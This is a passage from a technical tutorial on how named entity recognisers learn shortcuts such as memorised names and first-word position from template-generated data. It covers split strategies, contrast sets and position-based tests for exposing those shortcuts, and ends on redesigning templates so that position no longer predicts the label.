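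Entities in natural text also have recurring neighbouring words, which vary by corpus. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) counted two such patterns. In the test set of MUC-6, an older news corpus, 35% of the person entities follow a title such as "Mr.", compared with under 3% in CoNLL-2003. In the CoNLL-2003 test set, 32% of the organisations occur in sports scores such as "France 0 Italy 1", while none do in MUC-6.

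Agarwal and colleagues then trained recurrent networks that could use only the words before a token or only the words after it. On MUC-6, where titles come before names, the network that used the preceding words had the higher F1 (64.7 compared with 59.2). On CoNLL-2003, where scores come after team names, the network that used the following words did better (56.6 compared with 50.8). These F1 values cover all entity types, so the two patterns explain only part of the differences, but both differences are in the expected direction.

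A recogniser is sometimes right to rely on a neighbouring word. It should use "Mr." to identify "Apple" as a person in "Mr. Apple". "Works at" is also good evidence for an organisation, although "Maria works at night" is an exception. "At" by itself is much weaker evidence, because it often introduces a time or an event in English. It never does so in the four templates, so they don't train a model to distinguish "works at" from "at", or to check whether the next word could be an organisation.

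### Memorised and familiar names

When recognisers train on natural text, they rely mainly on the names themselves. Agarwal and colleagues compared systems that had only the word, only its context, or both. They trained the systems on CoNLL-2003 and tested them on its own test set and on Wikipedia text, and then trained and tested them separately on MUC-6. These are the token-level F1 scores:

| System | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
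|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of words from the training data | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Classifier using only the word's vector | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| Recurrent network, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| Recurrent network, word and context | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| BERT, word and context | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |

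The lookup table uses only the list rule, giving each word its most frequent tag from the training data and tagging unknown words O. On CoNLL-2003, it still beat both systems that relied on context. The classifier did better than the lookup table because its pretrained word vectors also let it recognise names that resemble those in the training data. The context-only scores for BERT may be too low because Agarwal and colleagues hid the words only in testing, not during fine-tuning.

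Agarwal and colleagues also built a network with two adjustable gates, one for the word and one for its context. A higher gate value lets more of that information through. For entities, the context gate averaged 0.906 whether the prediction was right or wrong. The word gate averaged 0.831 for correct predictions and 0.651 for errors. They take this as a sign that the network relied too heavily on the word.

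Context often gives too little information, however. When people guessed the type of a hidden word in 200 cases that the context-only recurrent network had got wrong, they were right in only 23.5%. In another 55.5%, most of them agreed on a wrong type, and in the rest they had no majority answer. Preferring the name is therefore often sensible, but the models also miss useful context. Always choosing the correct answer when either BERT or the recurrent network had it would raise the F1 from context alone on CoNLL-2003 to 83.7, compared with the 51.6 and 59.8 they achieved separately.

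The randomisation tests by Lin and colleagues, described earlier, also measured how much their BERT tagger depends on names. Their corpus labels descriptions and pronouns as well as proper names. The overall F1 fell from 81.76 to 62.28 when repeated random strings replaced the original mentions, and to 51.58 when every mention got a new string.

| Type | Original names | Repeated random strings | New random strings |
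|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.31 | 73.41 | 61.78 |
| Organisations | 76.49 | 44.34 | 39.40 |
| Countries, cities and similar | 80.89 | 49.71 | 33.27 |

The model memorised the repeated strings well. On strings from the training data, its precision was 82.5% and its recall was 76.3%, but both were below 50% on new strings. The difference was much smaller with the original names, where recall was 89.1% for names in the training data and 79.1% for the others. Ordinary names resemble one another, so a model can recognise names it has not memorised.

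Standard benchmarks hide how much models rely on memorised names, because the same names recur in the training and test sets. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, found that 52% of the entity mentions in the CoNLL-2003 test set, and 67% of those in the OntoNotes test set, also occur in the corresponding training set in exactly the same form and with the same type. On CoNLL-2003, a recogniser using BERT's vectors scored an F1 of 95.7 on these repeated mentions, 88.8 on mentions that shared at least one word with a training mention, and 82.2 on new ones. When they trained it on CoNLL-2003 and tested it on social-media text, it scored only 32.4 on new mentions.

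Only 14% of the person mentions in the CoNLL-2003 test set appear in full in the training set, compared with 82% of the locations. Another 43% of the person mentions share a first name or surname with a training mention. Recognising people therefore depends less on a memorised list and more on what their names have in common.

### Which is easier to learn, the name or its context?

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust NER Datasets*, measured how much a model can learn from each. They fine-tuned one BERT model to predict an entity's type from the name alone and another to predict it from the sentence with the name masked. For an input x with the correct type y, the information gained is

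PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | nothing)

where the second probability comes from a model that receives an empty input. If a quarter of all entities are people and the model assigns "Maria" a 95% probability of being one, the name provides log₂(0.95/0.25), or about 1.9 bits. The value is negative when the input misleads the model. For the person "Mr. Apple", whose name suggests a company, the context provided 1.63 bits and the name −6.62.

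On average, the name provided more information than the context in all six datasets tested, which included news, biomedical text and tweets. In most individual examples, though, the two were about equally informative. This was true of 78% of the entities in CoNLL-2003, where the context was clearly more informative for only 8%.

Ma and colleagues then trained a recogniser on 1,000 random CoNLL-2003 examples and added 1,000 more of one kind. They tested it on names it had not trained on, and on ambiguous names that could belong to several types:

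| Training data | New names | Ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random examples | 64.28 | 40.74 |
| With 1,000 where the name is easier | 63.77 | 40.91 |
| With 1,000 where both are about equal | 64.05 | 41.55 |
| With 1,000 where the context is easier | 67.96 | 44.93 |

Only the examples with an easier context clearly helped in both tests. The balanced examples helped little, even though their contexts were informative. Ma and colleagues concluded that a model tends to use the name when the name and the context are equally easy. They tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters and doubted whether the conclusion would hold for large language models.

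Later work on larger models has not settled whether they rely on memorised names. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to write out a sentence with its entities marked. When they replaced the labels PER, ORG, LOC and MISC in the training data with the letters A to D but kept the names, the average F1 on CoNLL-2003 changed by no more than 0.17 points. They conclude that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of entity and label, but a model trained on the new labels could learn that "Maria" is a B just as easily as that "Maria" is a PER.

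One example from Zhan and colleagues suggests strong reliance on what a name usually means. In a sentence about "Permian" cash prices, Llama-3.1-8B tagged "Permian" as a location, although the CoNLL-2003 guidelines put such adjectives under MISC. They attribute the error to knowledge from pretraining that associates the word with a region. Wrong entity types made up 38.2% of this model's errors, compared with 29.0% for an older BERT-based recogniser.

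A more direct test replaces the names and leaves the rest of the text alone. *MemoReason* (2026) reports such a test for question answering over documents. On 400 questions whose answers did not change, replacing the names lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 58.25% to 54.47%. The model therefore used familiar names even where they were irrelevant to the answer, but the effect was small.

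The form of a name can also be a cue. *FLUKE* (2025) reports that all the recognisers it tested except BERT depended heavily on capital letters. Most also detected names from outside the English-speaking world more easily. A recogniser can use these features without having memorised the particular name.

### Natural text repeats names, templates repeat contexts

The recognisers in these experiments relied too much on names and too little on context. The first-word rule has the opposite fault, because it ignores the name. A model that relies most on whatever its training data repeat can develop either fault.

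In a news corpus, "Germany" appears in hundreds of different sentences, so its identity is a more dependable guide to the tag than any one of those sentences. Templates reverse this. The sentence around the name stays the same while the name changes. How far they reverse it depends on the number of fillers:

| Data | How often names recur | How often contexts recur | Main cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 52% of test mentions are in the training set | mostly varied, apart from patterns such as sports scores | names |
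| Shaib and colleagues | about 2 examples per subject | about 1,270 examples per grammatical pattern | wording |
| Four templates, 50 people | 100 sentences per person | 1,000 to 1,500 sentences per template | not tested |
| Four templates, 5,000 sentences with 5,000 people | 1 sentence per person | 1,250 sentences per template on average | not tested |

The first two rows fit the explanation, but they also differ from each other in task and model. Experiments that changed how often strings were repeated within one dataset give better evidence. When Lin and colleagues stopped repeating their random strings, the tagger learned more from the context.

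Ma and colleagues changed the contexts instead. They replaced the least informative 40% of contexts in CoNLL-2003 with repeats of more informative ones. A BERT recogniser trained on the result improved from 70.89 to 78.41 on new names and from 44.48 to 55.70 on ambiguous ones, but lost about 1.5 points on the ordinary test set. Repeating clear contexts thus made the model use context more. Some of the gain may have come from the clearer contexts rather than the repetition, but scores still rose to 76.69 on new names and 50.20 on ambiguous ones when they replaced randomly chosen contexts.

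Besides repetition, the recogniser is influenced by the large amount of information about names that a pretrained encoder already contains. In the running example, the name and its context each determine the type completely, so every entity is balanced by Ma and colleagues' measure. In their natural-text experiments, the recogniser tended to use the name for balanced entities. A template-trained BERT might do the same, especially if its name signal is strong, as in the more favourable rows of the classifier example.

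Two differences make this less likely with templates. The balanced examples in CoNLL-2003 had many different contexts, which a model would have to learn separately, whereas the four templates provide only four contexts. The CoNLL-2003 examples also came from a corpus where people's names occur in many positions, so position alone could not identify them. The question remains open because none of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here trained the same recogniser on both kinds of data and compared how much it used names, neighbouring words and position.

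The difference matters for choosing a remedy. Adversarial training that discourages a recogniser from relying on names addresses the fault that natural text produces. It could worsen the opposite fault in a model trained on templates, which already relies too little on names. Longer lists of fillers make the list rule harder to learn, but do not change the fixed words or the position cue.

The templates use only 50 people and repeat both names and contexts, so a model could learn any mixture of the rules. A random split would not show which mixture it had learned, because almost every name in the test sentences also appears in the training sentences, next to the same verbs.

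## Tests that separate position from meaning

If a developer randomly splits the 5,000 sentences into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, no test sentence duplicates a training sentence. But both sets contain all four templates and all the names, so the position rule, the fixed-word rule, the list rule and the name rule all get an F1 of 1 for persons.

Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, measured how much such a split can inflate a system's score. They studied text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, and built a system that could only reuse queries from its training data. A recurrent network chose a stored query and, much like an entity recogniser, tagged each word of the question with O for no slot or with the slot it should fill in the query, such as "city1". On the standard split, where the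 same query could appear in training and test with different names in it, the system answered 80% of questions about university courses and 95% of questions about restaurants. When the researchers put all questions with the same query on the same side of the split, it answered no questions correctly in either set.

The system was bound to score zero because it could not produce a new query, but more flexible models did little better on these two datasets. The score of one model, which wrote queries word by word and could copy names from the question, fell from 70% to 0% on courses and from 100% to 4% on restaurants. On a dataset with hardly any repeated queries, its score fell only from 81% to 74%. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, because the standard split is still useful when the data cover everything that users will ask. That could be true for a recogniser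 that only processes one fixed form.

### Holding out templates and names

A split by template puts all sentences generated from one template in the same set, whether training, validation or test. The instructions for Presidio's data generator, which Microsoft publishes in its presidio-research repository, include this step after sentence generation. If the templates come from a real dataset, nearly every original sentence is its own template, so the split mainly keeps refilled copies of a sentence together. With four handwritten templates, the split removes a large part of the training data.

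If the developer holds out the template "{PER} flew to {LOC} .", the split exposes one shortcut. A fixed-word rule learned from the other three templates covers only "works", "lives" and "joined", so it misses the person in all 1,500 test sentences.

A test set can share names with the training data even when it shares no sentences, so the names need to be split too. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of detecting false answers from language models, describes this problem in a dataset with several questions about each scientist. An ordinary 80/20 split repeats no question but puts the same people on both sides, which the study calls entity-level data leakage. In the running example, a developer could hold out a fifth of each list: 10 people, 4 organisations and 6 places. This leaves 3,200 sentences with only training names and 200 with only held-out names. The other 1,600 mix the two,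 for example by pairing a training person with a held-out city, so the developer has to drop them or use them as a separate test.

The table gives the F1 for persons that each rule would get, counting F1 as 0 when a rule marks nobody.

| Test sentences | Position rule | Fixed-word rule | List rule | Name rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New template, training names | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
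| Training templates, new names | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New template, new names | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The position rule gets a perfect score in every row. Holding out a template does not reveal the shortcut, because the held-out template also starts with a person.

A stricter definition of "template" would not help either. Earlier text-to-SQL splits masked only the values in a query, so two queries with the same structure but different column names could fall on opposite sides of the split. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) masks the column names too. If a developer similarly masks the verbs, prepositions and entity types in the running example, three of the four templates become identical. Only "{PER} joined {ORG} last year ." has a different structure, and a model trained on the other three would still find a person in first position there.

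Small numbers of templates also make the test coarse. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising the structure of forms, has 70 templates with 100 documents each. It uses 49 templates for training, 10 for validation and 11 for testing, so each test template makes up 9.09% of the test set. The test forms have four to six regions, while the training forms have one to eight, so the benchmark cannot measure performance on the simplest or most complex forms. A developer with only four sentence templates may have a test set with a single sentence structure. The developer can train four models, holding out a different template each time, but none of the four tests will contain a person in second place.

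### Sentences in which the cue and the label disagree

Exposing the position rule takes test sentences that the templates cannot produce. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a method for building such tests from software engineering. Their method, CheckList, has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples of one ability.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction.
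- A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the prediction in a known way.

The last two need no labelled text, because the tester compares the model's predictions before and after the change.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to sentiment models, including three commercial services as of late 2019. Replacing one person's name with another should not change a tweet's sentiment, but it changed the prediction in 2.4% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing a place name changed it in 6.4% to 20.8%. Two of the models, based on BERT and RoBERTa, had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on their benchmark. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

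In the same year, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that dataset builders should also edit some of their test examples by hand, making small changes that usually alter the correct answer. In one example from a parsing dataset, "I need to get a job at the earliest opportunity" becomes "I need to get a job at House of Pies". An entity recogniser should find an organisation only in the edited sentence, so the pair would also expose a model that tags whatever follows "at".

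A model passes one of these contrast sets only if it gets every version right, a measure that Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency. They built sets for ten datasets, and for many of them, roughly 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals. Failing a set shows that a model has not learned the task properly, but a model can pass without having learned it, because nobody can write every possible variation. Gardner and colleagues advise against checking a model's answers while writing the edits, since this tailors the test to that model's mistakes.

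Adding "Yesterday" to the start of "Maria flew to Oslo" changes the first word, but "Maria" still names a person, so the scoring program must match tags to words rather than positions. The generator can update the offsets automatically. "Yesterday" and a space add ten characters, so Maria's offsets change from 0–5 to 10–15.

The following table applies six changes to sentences from the running example. The last four columns list the words that get the tag PER.

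| Change | Input | What stays the same | Position rule | Fixed-word rule | Name rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening word | Yesterday Maria flew to Oslo. | The original words and their order | Yesterday | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Name moved by rewording | Oslo is home to Maria. | Both names and roughly the meaning | Oslo | none | Maria | Maria |
| Ordinary word in first place | Everyone flew to Oslo. | Everything after the first word | Everyone | Everyone | none | none |
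| Nonsense filler | Of flew to Oslo. | Everything after the first word | Of | Of | none | none |
| Name of another type | Lufthansa flew to Oslo. | Everything after the first word | Lufthansa | Lufthansa | none | none |
| Shifted position numbers | Maria flew to Oslo. (words numbered from 2) | All words and their order | none | Maria | Maria | Maria |

The position rule fails all six tests, but other rules would also fail some of them, so the developer has to look at the pattern of failures. Three of the changes leave the verb right after the first word, so a wrong tag in those tests could come from either the position or the verb. "Everyone likes Oslo" separates the two, because only the position rule still marks "Everyone".

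The test also needs a second reworded sentence. "Oslo is home to Maria" moves the name and removes the verb "lives", so either change could cause an error. "Oslo is where Maria lives" moves the name but keeps the verb next to it. Wrong tags can also suggest which cue the model is using. In the templates, the word after "to" is always a place, so a model that tags "Maria" as a place in "Oslo is home to Maria" is probably using the preposition. If it tags "Oslo" as a person, it is probably using position.

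An invented name is more useful after an opening word than in first place, because all three rules then give different answers. In "Yesterday Blorf flew to Oslo", the position rule marks "Yesterday", the fixed-word rule marks "Blorf" and the name rule marks nothing. A human reader would choose "Blorf".

### Why replacing names is not enough

Existing robustness tests for NER often replace one name with another of the same type. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, made six such test sets from the natural-text corpus OntoNotes. One replaced every person's name with "Dodo", and the other five used names generated by Faker. The table gives the F1 on person names for three widely used tools trained on the original corpus.

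| People's names in the test set | Stanza | spaCy | SparkNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 93.29 | 93.51 | 93.11 |
| "Dodo" | 93.00 | 91.51 | 82.98 |
| US names | 88.18 | 92.13 | 90.48 |
| Indian names | 90.35 | 90.84 | 91.22 |
| Indian women's names | 90.15 | 91.37 | 90.26 |
| Thai women's names | 80.75 | 83.64 | 80.61 |

The sixth set replaced countries, cities and similar places with Irish ones, and F1 for that type fell from about 95 to between 68 and 74. Overall F1 fell much less than F1 for the replaced type. With Thai women's names, Stanza's score for persons fell by more than twelve points, but its overall score fell by only about three, from 88.71 to 85.57.

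These tests can find memorised names but not the position rule, because every replacement stays in the place of the original name. A recogniser that tagged only first words would get the same score for persons on the original and all the altered test sets, so it would appear robust. Replacing "Maria" with "Lufthansa" is a better test for a template-trained model, because the correct tag changes while the position does not.

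### Moving a word without changing the text

The test in the last row of the earlier table keeps the words the same and replaces the position numbers that BERT normally assigns. If the developer leaves the start marker at 0 and numbers the words from 2, "Maria" gets the position embedding P[2], just as it does after "Yesterday", and no token gets P[1]. A recogniser that identifies the first word by P[1] then misses "Maria", although the sentence is identical to one from its training data.

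Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because "Maria" is still next to the start marker, and a model can use that marker instead of P[1] to recognise the first word. Comparing the results with those for "Yesterday Maria flew to Oslo" helps to show whether the model does this. If it misses "Maria" only after "Yesterday", it may be using the marker, or the added word may have disrupted its prediction.

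With rotary encodings, shifting every token equally has no effect, so the developer must again leave the marker where it is and move only the words. Large shifts are risky for any model. Sinha and colleagues found that they can reduce scores on quite different tasks. Repeating the sentence, as Ben Amor and colleagues did, also moves a name without rewording, but it makes the input much longer.

### Measuring errors by position

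Two measurements summarise the results. The first-word false positive rate is the share of first words that the model wrongly marks as people:

first-word false positive rate = first words wrongly tagged PER / first words that are not people

Recall by position is the usual recall, calculated separately for the names in each place k:

recall(k) = people in place k that the model finds / all people in place k

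These eight sentences, built from the running example, are enough to show the calculation:

1. Maria flew to Oslo.
2. Ahmed joined Lufthansa last year.
3. Yesterday Maria flew to Oslo.
4. Today Ahmed works at Lufthansa.
5. Last year Ahmed joined Lufthansa.
6. Oslo is home to Maria.
7. Everyone flew to Oslo.
8. Lufthansa flew to Oslo.

Six of the sentences do not open with a person. The sentences contain six people, with two in first position, two in second, one in third and one in fifth. The last row of the table below is for the classifier from an earlier section whose name and position signals were equally strong, assuming that "Lufthansa" and "Oslo" do not trigger its name signal.

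| Model | First-word false positive rate | Recall in first place | Recall in later places | F1 for persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position rule | 6/6 | 2/2 | 0/4 | 0.29 |
| Fixed-word rule | 2/6 | 2/2 | 3/4 | 0.77 |
| Name rule | 0/6 | 2/2 | 4/4 | 1 |
| Equal name and position signals | 0/6 | 2/2 | 0/4 | 0.50 |

Each measurement can miss a fault that the other reveals. The classifier with equal signals has the same false positive rate as the name rule, but finds no names in later positions. A model could also do the opposite and find names in every position, but also mark every first word as a name.

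Contrast consistency is stricter because a model passes only if it gets every sentence in a group right. Sentences 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8 form one group, all varying Maria's connection with Oslo. The position rule gets one of the five right, the fixed-word rule gets two and the name rule gets all five, so only the name rule passes. This measure helps show whether a model has any fault in the group, and the other two help identify the fault.

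Eight sentences are far too few for a real test. If a model makes no errors on six independent first words, its true error rate could be as high as 39% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With no errors on 300 first words, the limit falls to about 1%, but only if those words are reasonably independent. Filling "Yesterday {PER} flew to {LOC} ." 300 times mostly tests the model's response to one adverb, so the developer needs many different openings of different lengths.

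Capital letters can also raise the first-word false positive rate, since a model may mark any capitalised word that it does not recognise. Putting the first word in lower case, as in "yesterday Maria flew to Oslo", removes its capital without changing its position. If the false positive disappears, position alone did not cause it.

### Searching for unsuspected cues

The tests so far help only a developer who already suspects that the model relies on position. *UNMASK* describes an automated search for cues in text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The search keeps patterns that accompany one label unusually often in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, this filter reduced 625 proposals to ten.

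A strong pattern in the data need not affect the model, so the next step is to check the model's predictions. The test uses examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. It measures how often the classifier still predicts the label that usually goes with the pattern, and compares this rate with the rate on examples without the pattern. For the pattern "first in the sentence", the rate on examples with the pattern is the first-word false positive rate. In the eight sentences above, six first words and 25 later words are not people. The position rule wrongly marks all six of the first words and none of the later ones.

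This step would fail on the original template data because every sentence in it starts with a person. The developer would have to write sentences that start with something else. One of *UNMASK*'s optional filters could also remove the position cue before this step. The filter discards patterns that cover nearly all examples of a label, since they may be part of the label's definition, and "first in the sentence" covers every person in the four templates.

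The final step is to edit the text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, then measure the average change in the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edits had kept the correct label. Nine of the ten patterns passed this causal test for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing one form of word overlap lowered the probability by 15 percentage points on average.

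The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label did not pass the test for either model. It combined "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. *UNMASK* concludes that the models did not exploit this correlation, but that seems too strong. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation (7.9 points), which passed for both models. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm an effect.

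Changes in probability can also reveal that an NER model relies on a cue before that cue causes an error. In the classifier whose name signal was twice as strong as its position signal, the probability that "Maria" is a person fell from 0.99 in the first position to 0.92 in the second. The tag stayed the same, but the drop shows that the classifier was still using position. With a less familiar name or a confusing context, this reliance could change the tag.

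A test should find no effect where none exists. For sentiment, the edits removed opinion words but kept the opinion, and the probabilities changed by less than one point on average. A comparable check for a recogniser is to replace "Maria" with "Ahmed" as the first word of the sentence. If that changes the probability as much as adding "Yesterday" does, the model is sensitive to small changes in general, and the "Yesterday" result is weak evidence that it relies on position.

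### Is the added word itself the problem?

Adding "Yesterday" moves Maria, but it also introduces a word that the fine-tuning data did not contain and makes the sentence longer. A model that does not rely on position might still miss Maria because of the new word or the extra length. *UNMASK* acknowledges that an edit removing one pattern cannot keep every other property of the text fixed.

Control sentences can separate the two explanations:

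| Sentence | Contains a new word? | Maria's place | Model that relies on position | Model confused by a new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria flew to Oslo. | no | 1 | finds Maria | finds Maria |
| Maria flew to Oslo yesterday. | yes | 1 | finds Maria | misses Maria |
| Yesterday Maria flew to Oslo. | yes | 2 | misses Maria | misses Maria |
| Last year Maria flew to Oslo. | no | 3 | misses Maria | finds Maria |

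The second and fourth sentences are the informative ones. The second has the same new word and the same length as the third but keeps Maria first. The fourth moves Maria using only "last" and "year", which appear in the training template "{PER} joined {ORG} last year ." The match is imperfect because "last" is capitalised only in the test sentence and both words are in an unfamiliar position. Using many openings, such as "In May", "However," and "According to the report,", makes it less likely that one odd word explains the result.

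The developer can also run the same sentences through a recogniser that has the same architecture but was trained on natural text. Suppose that adding an opening before the name lowers this model's recall from 0.97 to 0.95, but lowers the template-trained model's recall from 0.98 to 0.20. The openings make the task only slightly harder, so they cannot account for most of the template-trained model's loss. This result would show that the training data are responsible, though it would not prove that the model relies on position.

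Natural rewordings avoid the added word. Mathews (2025), in *Evaluating Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition through Robustness Testing*, wrote templates that place people's names in many constructions, such as "Have you met {name} from the accounting department?" and "Although {name} was nervous, she performed well." The thesis lists 27 templates with 32 slots for people, and only five templates open with a name. With one-word names, the first-word rule would find 5 of the 32 people and make 22 false predictions, for a recall of 0.16 and a precision of 0.19.

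Recognisers trained on natural text do far better on these sentences. Mathews fine-tuned four versions of BERT on CoNLL-2003 or OntoNotes and generated 1,000 test sentences for each of six world regions. Most of the models found over 95% of the names from Asia, Europe and South America. The sentences are therefore not especially hard, so their wording would not explain a template-trained recogniser's failure on them. Mathews also trained each version with five random seeds, and the runs agreed closely (0.950 to 0.968, where 1 is perfect agreement). Runs trained on the four templates might agree less, because more rules fit those data.

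Recall was lower for names from North America and Oceania. Mathews traced this to names that are also ordinary words, such as "Mark", "Will" and "Hope". A second test set used only such names. The thesis gives recall figures from 89% to 94% for the same BERT model on this set, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Names that are also ordinary words, such as "Will", are useful for testing the name rule, which passes all six tests in the earlier table. In "Will Maria fly to Oslo?", the name rule marks both "Will" and "Maria", while the position rule marks only "Will". A model has to use the context to mark only "Maria".

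Mathews concludes that the models rely too much on capital letters and position. The evidence on capitals is direct, but the thesis reports no scores by position. These would be easy to measure because its templates place names anywhere from the first word to the eleventh.

### A held-out set of real text

Even carefully designed tests cover only the variations that the developer thought of, and they don't show how often each variation occurs in practice. If a recogniser failed on every sentence that opens with an airline's name, for example, this would hardly matter in an archive of family letters. Only real text from the intended use contains the variations in the right proportions.

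*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends three separate test sets: new documents from known templates, documents from templates or institutions absent from training, and documents from a later period or different recording conditions. Synthetic copies made from a template must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data as that template. For a recogniser trained entirely on handwritten templates, every real sentence counts as a new template, but if the developer later turns one into a training template, they must remove it from the test set.

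Text from another source can be a misleading substitute. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam trained the three NER systems only on news and tested them on several kinds of text. Stanza's F1 fell from 89.18 on news to 67.19 on telephone conversations, spaCy's from 82.64 to 51.64 and SparkNLP's from 89.47 to 63.08. A good score on news would have been a poor guide to performance on a call centre's transcripts.

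The choice of score also matters. Brundage tested every model on 3,750 real veterinary notes, separate from those used to generate the synthetic notes, and F1 barely reflected the rise in missed identifiers described earlier. When synthetic notes replaced 95% of the real training notes, F1 fell only from 0.847 to 0.820, while the share of documents with a missed identifier rose by half, from 3.64% to 5.45%. In another experiment, F1 was highest when none of the synthetic notes contained identifiers, but the share of documents with a miss was lowest when all of them did, so choosing a redaction tool's training data by F1 would have left more documents with missed identifiers.

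A real test set can also provide the two measurements by position without any added openings. In the email archive described earlier, one sentence in ten opens with a person and half contain one name. A sample of 500 sentences would therefore provide 450 first words that aren't names, for measuring the false positive rate, and 50 names in first place and 200 in later places, for measuring recall. If recall is much lower for the later names, it could be because those names are harder to recognise, perhaps because they occur in longer sentences. To find out whether position makes the difference, testers can reword some of those sentences so that the same name comes first, then check whether the model finds it.

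## Building datasets in which position does not predict the label

A developer whose recogniser fails these tests can start by repairing the templates. In the running example, four additions end the first-word rule's perfect record:

- Yesterday {PER} flew to {LOC} .
- {ORG} hired {PER} .
- {LOC} welcomed {PER} .
- Nobody called .

Four of the eight templates now open with a person, so if each template supplies an equal share of the sentences, P(PER | first) falls from 1 to 4/8. People also appear in second and third place, which raises P(PER | not first) from 0 to 3/30. Knowing whether a token comes first now removes only 0.11 of the 0.69 bits of uncertainty about whether it is a person, whereas in the original templates it removed all the uncertainty.

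In the simple classifier described earlier, the error on each person shrank to about 0.01 once position had enough weight, so the name weights hardly grew. But on the eight templates, a classifier that used only position could do no better than give every first word a probability of 0.5. Its errors would stay large, so the weights on other features would keep growing.

The developer has to set each template's share of the data deliberately. A program that fills the eight templates with every combination of the 50 people, 20 organisations and 30 places produces 9,001 sentences, and only one of them is "Nobody called." P(PER | first) is then 0.56. Choosing a template at random before choosing the fillers makes the shares equal, but an eighth of the data is then copies of one sentence, and a model can memorise "Nobody" as an exception. The developer needs many different sentences like it, such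 as "It rained all night" and "Nothing has arrived yet".

### The fixed words still give every tag away

A model can still tag all 38 tokens in the eight templates correctly without considering the token it is tagging. The words next to it are enough:

| Place of the token | Tag |
|---|---|
| Before "works", "lives", "flew" or "joined" | PER |
| After "hired" or "welcomed" | PER |
| Before "hired", or after "at" or "joined" | ORG |
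| Before "welcomed", or after "in" or "to" | LOC |
| Anywhere else | O |

The remedy is to use the same fixed words with different types. Three more templates, together with the existing one for places, form a set that differs only in the first word:

- {PER} welcomed {PER} .
- {ORG} welcomed {PER} .
- {LOC} welcomed {PER} .
- Nobody welcomed {PER} .

The first word has a different correct tag in each of the four sentences (PER, ORG, LOC or O), while its position and the words after it stay the same. If the four sentences are equally common, there are two bits of uncertainty about the tag, and only the word itself can reduce it.

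| Templates | P(PER given first) | P(PER given not first) | Tokens whose neighbours do not settle the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 1 | 0 | 0 of 21 |
| Eight | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 of 38 |
| Eleven | 0.45 | 0.15 | 4 of 50 |

Four tokens in 50 is a small share, so a model could treat "welcomed" as a special case and rely on neighbouring words everywhere else, much as models trained on MNLI could treat negated sentence pairs as exceptions. The developer therefore needs similar contrasts around the other fixed words, such as "Everyone lives in Oslo", "Lufthansa flew to Oslo" and "Maria works at night". The word after "welcomed" should also vary, since it refers to a person in all four sentences.

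Gardner and colleagues show that, in a task with two labels, such edits remove the link between a feature and the label in a biased dataset if they reverse the label half of the time. The other way is to flip every feature in every example, which is impossible with real sentences. They compared this result with two sets of edited examples. In a set of yes/no questions, the typical edit sensitivity (the rate at which edits reversed the label) was 0.43, and almost no single word predicted the answer afterwards. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and single words predicted it about as well as before. When an editor always turns praise into criticism, the critical words in the new reviews predict the new label just as well.

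For the "welcomed" set, this suggests making the first word a person in half of the sentences. If the generator then replaces first words at random from the same mix, half of the replacements will change whether the word is a person. Gardner and colleagues' proof assumes that features change independently. They admit that human edits cannot achieve this, so they offer the result as a guideline.

### Checking a larger set of templates

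Anyone can check eleven templates by eye, but checking three hundred requires a program. The program should count the tags for each position, each preceding word and each following word, and ideally also for capitalisation and sentence length. Any position, word or other feature that nearly always occurs with the same tag is a possible shortcut.

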